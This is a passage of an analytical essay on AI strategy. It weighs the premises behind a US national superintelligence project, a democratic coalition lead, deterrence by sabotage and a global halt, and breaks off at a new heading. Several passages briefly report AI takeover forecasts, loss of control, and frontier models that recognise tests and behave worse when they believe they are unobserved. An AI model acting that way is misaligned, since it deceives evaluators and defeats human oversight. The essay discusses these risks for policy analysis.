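# The premises behind four AI strategies: national project, democratic lead, deterrence by sabotage and global halt

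## Why a short timeline does not settle AI strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at it. A timeline is an estimate of how long until either exists. Since 2024, several groups have published strategies for a world in which superintelligence may be only years away. They start from much the same timeline but make incompatible recommendations. Some want the United States, or the democracies together, to stay ahead. Others want rival states to hold each other back, or everyone to stop.

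Two texts that name the same year recommend different strategies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that forecast AGI by about 2027. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he concludes that "the United States must win". In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers altogether during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. They call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

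Besides giving similar dates, Aschenbrenner and the forecasters all think China could steal the leading American laboratories' secrets. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should lock the laboratories down and keep racing, while Lifland and colleagues see the risk of theft as one more reason to pause.

### The four strategies

Aschenbrenner proposes a national project, a government-led US effort to build superintelligence before rivals do. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He wants the United States to have a long enough lead that it can use some of that time to work on safety.

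A democratic entente is a coalition of democracies that keeps a lead in AI and uses that lead to bargain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would guard its supply of advanced chips and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance so that, if the threat is credible, no state makes one.

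A halt is an internationally enforced stop to work towards superintelligence until people can do it safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, argues for one. It proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping that work on demand. Coordinated pacing is a milder strategy in which leading developers or states make a verified agreement to slow frontier AI when risks require it.

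### How widely people share the forecast

Short timelines were a minority view not long ago. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. By 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

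On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he means AI systems are in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That forecast is more about danger than capability, but a week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third, provided developers do not slow down.

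Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the Christiano interview, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade off. Part of the shift came from a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that he cites in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

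Some sceptics remain, but they doubt different things. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress rapidly accelerates. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, arguing that nobody has good evidence that AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a broader objection. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. However, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions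 and found that forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected less progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly more.

Erdil's opponent in that conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of an explosion in the same period above 50%. The two disagree about whether to pause now, which Erdil thinks is premature. But both think the world needs a real plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may prove necessary. So people do not need the same timeline to agree on some policies, and sharing one does not guarantee agreement.

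### Seven questions between forecast and recommendation

An auxiliary premise is an assumption, other than the timeline, that an argument needs to reach its recommendation. Anyone who argues from "superintelligence is near" to "therefore we should do this" has to answer seven questions, explicitly or implicitly, and the timeline is an answer to only one of them.

1. How soon? That depends on the event in question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date when a system with given capabilities exists, the date when it changes the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. A strategist should care most about the point of no return, since a treaty or a government project has to be working before then. An intelligence explosion would crowd all these dates together. Without one, years might separate them.

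2. How hard is alignment? Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If it fails badly enough the result is loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. Time is a convenient yardstick here: how much longer does it take to build a superintelligence that does what its makers intend than to build one that may not? Aschenbrenner's illustration is a delay of six months. Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades.

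3. Who leads, and by how much? A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the front-runner has now. It is in the same units as the delay for alignment, which makes the two easy to compare. Its worth also depends on the speed of progress, because one month in an intelligence explosion may hold what used to be a year of advances.

4. What does a lead buy? The largest possible prize is a decisive strategic advantage, superiority so great that no other actor can effectively resist its holder. President Trump gave the shortest version of this view at the United Nations in September 2026, in words that Sinha (2026) quotes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*: whoever wins "super intelligence", wins. Not everyone agrees. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence,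 and other writers who expect spies to wipe out any advantage quickly. If they are right, coming second is unpleasant but survivable.

5. Would rivals reciprocate, and could anyone check? Reciprocity is a rival's willingness to match one's restraint, and verification covers the ways for one party to check that another keeps an agreement. An agreement can fail for want of either. A willing rival whom nobody can inspect looks, from outside, much like a cheat preparing a breakout, which means leaving an agreement, openly or secretly, to reach superintelligence first. Governments are far apart on whether even to try. At the same UN meeting Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and within the hour Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

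6. Can states attack AI projects, or protect them? Attack includes theft as well as sabotage, and the two pull strategy in different directions. Easy theft shrinks the front-runner's lead, while easy sabotage gives a state that is behind some way of holding the front-runner back. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage works only within a band of security: tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, and loose enough that rival states can see each other's progress and disrupt it.

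7. Which is worse, a rival's victory or loss of control? This is partly a judgement of value. A permanent dictatorship and human extinction are both terrible, and people rank them differently. Probabilities come into it too, because someone who thinks the two equally bad will still want to know which of them a given policy makes likelier. And the choice may be a false one. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as high-risk both for loss of control and for locking in a bad political order, so in their judgement a country that races to escape one danger runs into both.

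The answers depend on one another, and the timeline affects several of them. If superintelligence is ten years off, there is time to negotiate inspections and build the equipment for them, but if it is one year off, inspectors will have to use equipment that already exists. Christiano's argument for pausing now depends on a link of this kind. He expects that developers will want to slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that doing so will be very risky, because with today's security somebody may steal the models, or the methods for building them, while they wait. So he wants them to stop and fix security before the explosion.

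### One timeline, opposite advice

An invented case shows how much the other answers can affect strategy. Country A can build superintelligence in two years at full speed, and country B is one year behind. Suppose alignment needs six extra months and B would ignore any pause. If A does the extra work, it finishes after two and a half years, still six months ahead of B. If A stops, B builds superintelligence after three years, carefully or not, so A's advisers tell it to keep building.

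In another case, A is still two years from the system and one year ahead of B, but alignment needs ten years of work and B will match a stop that A's inspectors can check. If A presses on, in two years it will have a system it cannot control. If A does the ten years of work alone, B will have a system it cannot control in year three. Only a joint stop leaves time for the work, so the same advisers would now tell A to stop, although the timeline has not changed.

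If alignment needs ten years and B will not stop, A has no good peaceful option, because racing ends in loss of control and stopping alone only postpones it by a year. A's defence ministry would then start to consider sabotaging B's data centres. If alignment needs six months and B would match a stop, A could keep going or agree with B on a joint six-month delay, and its choice will depend on how much it values being first.

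The date still matters for all four strategies because it determines how long any plan has to start working. Since the date is uncertain, Mowshowitz sensibly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

### Reconstructing the premises

Few strategy documents list their premises, so readers have to pick them out of the text. Barnett and Scher drew partly on other people's writing to set out four scenarios. They found the earlier versions often vague and warned that they might have misrepresented someone's views.

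Authors in this field mix predictions with recommendations, so it helps to separate the two. Aschenbrenner's claim that the US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is a forecast, and the project could be a mistake even if the forecast comes true.

The argument that remains is roughly that a forecast $F$ and auxiliary premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together support a recommendation $R$. Some of the $A_i$ are stated. The reader has to supply the others, choosing the weakest assumption that makes each step work so as not to attribute more to the author than the argument requires. The reader can then test each premise by removing it, keeping the rest, and checking whether $R$ still follows. If it does, the author can give up that premise and keep the conclusion, however many pages the premise fills.

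In calling for a pause, Lifland and colleagues state that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, that companies are not on track to align it, and that China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it. They leave at least one assumption unstated in that passage, which is that while the pause lasts and before any agreement exists, Chinese developers will either hold back too or stay too far behind to build such a system themselves. If that assumption is wrong, the pause might only change who builds it.

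The case for a pause doesn't seem to need the premise about theft, since unaligned AI is reason enough to pause. It also doesn't seem to need the premise about alignment if one thinks, with Christiano, that weak security alone justifies waiting. But it needs at least one of the two. A reader who tested them one at a time would discard both and be left with a short timeline and no reason to pause, so premises that can substitute for each other have to be tested together.

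The same test helps with the two texts that agreed on 2027. Moving either forecast by a year would make its proposals more or less urgent, but it would not lead Aschenbrenner to advocate pausing or Lifland and colleagues to advocate racing. A different view of whether China would hold back might change their positions. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", while Lifland and colleagues are counting on an agreement.

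## The case for a national project to build superintelligence first

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty because of several other things he believes about superintelligence, and most of them have nothing to do with the date. His essay runs to more than 150 pages and never lists these beliefs, but put in order they go roughly like this:

1. By about 2027, AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
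2. Hundreds of millions of copies will then automate AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into about a year. Superintelligence will follow by 2030.
3. A country that has superintelligence a year or two before its rivals can defeat them, even if they have nuclear weapons.
4. China can compete, by building more computing capacity than the United States and stealing its algorithms.
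5. The Chinese Communist Party could use such power to set up a dictatorship that never ends, so an American victory is far better than a Chinese one.
6. Alignment is solvable, but developers may need some extra months to get it right, and only a country well ahead can spare them.
7. No treaty will hold until one side has clearly won.
8. Private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, and nobody should trust a chief executive with a weapon this powerful.
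9. So the United States should run a government project with its democratic allies, and start early.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes his main claim about the project as "not normative, but descriptive". But he also recommends the project, since he calls it the only sane option and wants the government to begin sooner rather than later. Steps 3 to 8 have to support that recommendation.

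Aschenbrenner gets the date by extending trend lines. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms add the same again. Over four years that compounds to $10^{(0.5+0.5)\times 4} = 10^4$, a 10,000-fold increase, and he expects nearer 100,000-fold. He compares OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, to a preschooler and its 2023 model, GPT-4, to a smart high-school student, and expects a second jump of that size by the end of 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that assumptions like these needed much more scrutiny.

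### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and attackers normally want to outnumber dug-in defenders by three to five times. The ground war lasted 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

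To apply this to superintelligence, he has to estimate how much AI would speed up military progress. He expects AI researchers to fit a century of it into less than a decade, so each calendar year would bring at least ten years' worth. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the same lead the coalition had. If AI only doubled the pace, the same two or three years would equal four to six, and rivals often live with gaps of that size. So the analogy depends much more on how fast progress becomes than on when AGI arrives.

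A country that leads in research must also turn that lead into weapons. The coalition had spent years manufacturing its equipment and training people to use it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robot factories, which would then produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before anyone had built many new weapons.

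Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so he has to argue separately that a lead would defeat a country that has them. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the rest of the nuclear force, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. As an early example, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. That would still let three through, and the prospect of three nuclear warheads landing on cities would deter most governments. A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If it can't be done, the claim that the United States *must* win is harder to defend.

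The case for hurrying also depends on a rival being close behind. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected America's better algorithms to give it the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He thought China could make up the difference by building larger clusters and stealing the algorithms. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. Chinese AI chips gave perhaps two to three times less performance for the money, but chips account for only part of the cost of a data centre. A spy could pass on the essentials of the algorithms in an hour's phone call. Stealing a trained model would help China even more, because it could immediately use copies of the model to start its own intelligence explosion.

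### The lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI and takes the danger seriously. He explains in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* that developers train current models partly by having people rate their answers, and that this stops working once people can't judge those answers. For example, if a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater wouldn't know whether the code hid a security backdoor.

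He still thinks the problem is solvable. Developers would first align models only somewhat smarter than people. AI assistants could help the raters by pointing out suspicious lines. Researchers could study whether good behaviour on easy problems carries over to hard ones, and look inside the model for signs of lying. Developers would then use millions of copies of these models to help align their successors. He calls this muddling through, and concedes that, given the stakes, it is in some sense a terrible plan.

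In the middle of the intelligence explosion, developers might want to stop for six months to make sure they were still in control, or move a large share of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. A country with a two-year lead could take the six months and still be a year and a half ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects it to press on. He fears misaligned AI but still wants to race because he thinks only a country with a large lead would have time to be careful.

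Even when a country's lead is longer than the delay, its leaders have to be willing to accept that delay. This creates a tension in Aschenbrenner's argument, because the more decisive a few months might be in war, the more reluctant a president will be to give up six. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety, and he admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle such decisions well either.

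His six-month figure also depends on developers being able to measure whether a model is aligned, since otherwise they won't know when to resume. Measuring this has become harder because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier systems can now often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

### Why the treaty comes last

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence has to come after it is built, whereas most people who fear losing control of AI want the agreement first. He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side will therefore be tempted to break a treaty even if it wants one, and will suspect the other of having already done so.

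In a footnote he compares two kinds of arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much from a crash programme to build more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build a few would have a huge advantage. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble the second case. That is a serious objection to a treaty, but it too depends on small leads being decisive. If they aren't, the other parties have time to respond when they catch a country cheating.

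He expects an agreement eventually. Once it was clear that it would win, the United States would offer China and others a deal, promising to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept safety rules, since they could no longer hope to win. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. He calls this the only path shown to work.

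The history fits Aschenbrenner's case less well than he suggests. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for nineteen years, and the two rivals backed the treaty together. The treaty was closer to the agreement between competitors that Aschenbrenner thinks fanciful than to the terms a winner offers the losers. China would also have to believe an American promise of noninterference, even though nobody could punish the United States for breaking it.

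### What the government would run, and how it would protect it

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud computing companies, rather than a military takeover. It might work through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because he doesn't want the project hidden from Congress, as the original Manhattan Project was.

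Pooling the country's chips would lengthen the lead as well. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that putting existing computing power under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. A full national effort could reach a scale by the end of 2027 that would otherwise take until about 2030, and its annual cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's was during the Apollo programme. If China doesn't respond with a project of its own, one extra year would provide half of the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner calls healthy.

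He thinks security alone would justify a government project, because no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring and would not be entirely free to leave. The most capable models would run on computers with no connection to the outside world, and guards would protect the buildings.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, suggests that even this would not be enough. It concludes that China and other powers have probably already penetrated the American AI effort. American data centres also rely on Chinese supply chains, so a project that used existing components could end up with surveillance or sabotage devices in its most sensitive buildings. Most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.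 On Aschenbrenner's timetable, officials who started in 2027 and expected superintelligence by 2030 would have to choose between installing hardware they didn't trust and waiting for replacements.

### Two other American plans to win the race

People often mention Aschenbrenner's project together with a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. In November 2024 the Commission made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) reproduces the passage asking Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. By AGI the Commission meant systems that would surpass the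 sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

The Commission's reasoning was thinner than Aschenbrenner's. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters (carried by ThePrint) that "China is racing towards AGI", and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way government and industry could work together. The recommendation covers funding, contracts and priority. It still calls for a race, but has no counterpart to the six-month delay, which was the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that was supposed to make racing safe.

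The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, relies on private companies to win, with no state-run project. The government's role is to remove obstacles, help companies build data centres and power plants, and sell American AI to allies. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan also encourages companies to publish open models that anyone can download, whereas Aschenbrenner worries that open release would hand American superintelligence to China. He and the administration both want to beat China, but the administration rejects step 8, the claim that companies can't be trusted with the job. Without that claim, the aim of beating China leads to deregulation instead of a national project.

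### What has become of the forecast

As of early December 2026, the American government has no AGI project. Private companies are paying for the build-out that Aschenbrenner thought would take trillions from Congress. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper for the Commission, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend more than $400 billion on it in 2026. Washington has begun to discuss ownership. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) considers whether the government might hold shares in AI companies to spread the wealth from AI, which would fall far short of putting officials in charge of a weapon.

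None of this refutes the prediction, whose deadline is the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to react late and all at once, and compared this to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring covid to shutting down within weeks. A quiet 2026 is therefore weak evidence against his forecast. For the same reason, almost nothing that happens before the deadline could count against it. He doesn't appear to have withdrawn the forecast, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, among other later commentary, still presents it as his view.

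The Commission has turned more visibly to other priorities. It put a new federal body for economic statecraft first on its 2025 list of recommendations, according to the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In the same report, it called for a large quantum technology programme, arguing that whoever leads in quantum and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). In August 2026 the Commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026).

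Its picture of China has also changed. Luong describes a country that hopes to lead by using cheap open models in factories, logistics and robots rather than through a single breakthrough. She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because American export controls keep the best chips out of reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026). If Chan is right, China was not yet racing to build AGI in 2024, when the Commission wanted to get there first.

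### The trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the case for racing by examining what else follows from its premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

The first danger is war. If an American success would leave China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders have as much reason to stop the project as Americans have to build it. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres or chip factories and gamble that the war would stay limited. China might not attack if it didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but satellites, power consumption and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. China might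 also hold off if it still expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. A two-year lead gives American researchers time for alignment, but it also gives Beijing reason to think that waiting means defeat. Good security has a similar drawback. China keeps up as long as its spies can steal the research, so stopping them gives it more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players risk nothing by starting a war in a game, so the result is better evidence that governments would be tempted to attack than that they would do it.

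Even if nobody attacks, the builders may lose control of the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that if superintelligence would give its builder military dominance, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat every army can also defeat the country that built it. And one country can only pull that far ahead if progress is extremely fast, because otherwise its rivals would see the danger and catch up. If each year brings ten years of progress in weapons, as the Gulf War analogy assumes, researchers may also face something like ten years of progress in AI systems, with one year to work out how to control them.

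The remaining danger is a coup at home. Whoever commanded a superintelligence that could overpower China could also overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. If officials ran the project in haste and in secret, there would be little room for oversight. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to prevent such abuse, and mentions generals who refuse illegal orders. But he also explains that a perfectly obedient robot army would free a Chinese dictator from any fear of rebellion, and it would do the same for an American president.

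Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They think even far-from-perfect inspections could reassure both sides, because the data centres are too big to hide.

### The best reply

Defenders of a national project can start from an example in the same paper. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If American leaders regard both outcomes as equally disastrous, they will build. The other two dangers can go into the same sum. Let $w$ be the chance that the project provokes a disastrous war, $c$ the chance of losing control if it doesn't, $d$ the chance that the project destroys democracy at home if both of those go well, and $q$ the chance that a rival builds superintelligence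 if the United States abstains. Treating all these outcomes as equally bad, building is the better choice only if

$$1-(1-w)(1-c)(1-d) < q.$$

If $c$ is 10% and the other two dangers are zero, the left side is 10%, which is below 20%. If all three dangers are 10%, the left side rises to about 27% and the United States should hold back. So a defender of the national project has to argue that the three dangers are small or that $q$ is large.

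Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they give its supporters some reason to think that it would not provoke a war early on. They suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the United States has no reason to race if China is so unworried, but this overlooks how China's view could change. Aschenbrenner expects China to take superintelligence seriously later, as AI becomes visibly powerful, and a country that expects a serious rival in two years has good reason to build up its lead now. Rendall and colleagues think that the danger of war returns at that point, because if one side were plainly in an intelligence explosion, the other might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba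 in 1962.

Supporters of a national project answer the worry about domestic power by arguing that private control may be no better. If nobody stops superintelligence, somebody will command it, and Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with that power could overthrow the government. A state project could at least have rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. These points are a good argument against leaving the work to private companies, but they don't answer someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence yet.

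The strongest evidence for a large $q$ comes from Katzke and Futerman, who concede that their confidence in inspections assumes superintelligence requires enormous data centres. If developers could spread the training over many small sites, or find algorithms that needed far fewer chips, a secret project would be much easier to hide. Luong reports that in 2025 better designs and training methods improved models without making them larger, and that Chinese laboratories came close to the frontier with much less computing power. If that continues, inspectors will find it harder each year to rule out a breakout.

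But $q$ also depends on what the United States does. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, a publicly announced Manhattan Project is one of the likelier things to change their minds. Someone who accepts the argument about timing therefore has a reason to tighten security and extend the American lead as quietly as possible, rather than launch the Manhattan Project-style program the Commission recommended in 2024.

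## The case for a coalition of democracies that keeps a lead

Dario Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, but he would have companies build the AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more of the world joined, the holdouts would be alone against a stronger opponent and would do better to stop competing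 and take the same bargain.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. By powerful AI he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. His forecast is close to Aschenbrenner's, and both men fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such systems. Amodei recommends a different strategy because of what he believes about chips and about what a lead is good for.

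### From chips to a lead

Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users both take enormous numbers of advanced chips. A small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominates production of those chips and the equipment to make them, so a few friendly governments can largely decide who gets them. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks refusing to sell them to China may be the most important thing a government can do. He estimates that China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years.

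This case depends more on the timeline than the case for a national project does. Amodei concedes in a footnote that denying China chips can't hold it back for more than a few years, because it will learn to build its own. If powerful AI arrived in 2040, the controls would have stopped working long before and would no longer give democracies a lead. Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips even then, since China means to develop its own industry anyway and American chips would only help it in the meantime.

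Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, set the United States and its allies a target of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company thought this was achievable and that the best American models were already at least several months ahead of China's. The allies would have to close two routes around the controls, access to chips and distillation. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which American law doesn't prevent because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In distillation, a Chinese laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, collects its model's answers, and trains a cheaper model on them.

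Some critics of the controls think Chinese engineers will respond to scarcity by learning to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work. As AI takes over that research, the side with more chips will in effect have more researchers. This is a good answer about who makes a discovery first, but it doesn't settle how long the discovery stays private. How much the controls can extend the lead depends on why Chinese models are so close today. Better enforcement might add a year if distillation and smuggled chips explain most of that closeness, but it will add much less if Chinese researchers would have got nearly as far without them.

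### Spending the lead

In January Amodei described the lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. As with Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, the time available depends on the size of the lead. If the coalition wanted to stay at least six months ahead, a 24-month lead would give developers 18 extra months for safety, and a 12-month lead would give them six. A lead of several months would leave almost no extra time, which is why he wants tighter controls first.

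A country's lead doesn't automatically give its companies time for safety work. If China is two years behind but two American companies are a month apart, the first to take six months for safety falls behind the other. Amodei therefore wants a common legal framework for companies inside the democracies. This adds a demanding premise, because companies can use the lead for safety work only if governments make all the leading ones do so together. Amodei admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals, and blames the trillions of dollars a year at stake. A single government project could use its lead this way more easily, since it would have no domestic rival.

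The strategy also assumes that a year or two of extra care would make a significant difference to alignment. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk, but he rejects arguments from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. In his experience, models pick up humanlike characters from their training text rather than relentlessly pursuing a single goal, and developers can then strengthen a good character. Anthropic does this with a "constitution", a document describing the values its model Claude should have. Amodei thought the company could feasibly train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the document's spirit.

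Amodei doesn't rely on that alone. He also wants researchers to look inside models for signs of deception. But models that can recognise a test are as much a problem for his buffer as for Aschenbrenner's six months. Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

By May, Anthropic had proposed another use for the lead. It still argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. But in its good scenario for 2028, American laboratories release models that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules and norms for AI. The American lead is also growing in this scenario. That is hard to reconcile with using the lead as a buffer, because rivals catch up when developers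 slow down to take precautions. Both could happen only if the leaders' advantage compounds so quickly that they can slow down and still pull away.

The May paper also denies that the contest is a race with a finish line. Anthropic expects a continuing struggle for advantage, in which China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Amodei's essays sometimes suggest a more decisive outcome. In January he worried about a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and nobody can catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A gap that large would effectively end the contest. If nobody wins outright, however, the coalition has to stay ahead indefinitely, but Amodei expects its controls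 to work for only a few years. It would therefore have to use its lead, while it lasted, to bring other countries into the coalition.

### How the offer differs from a national project

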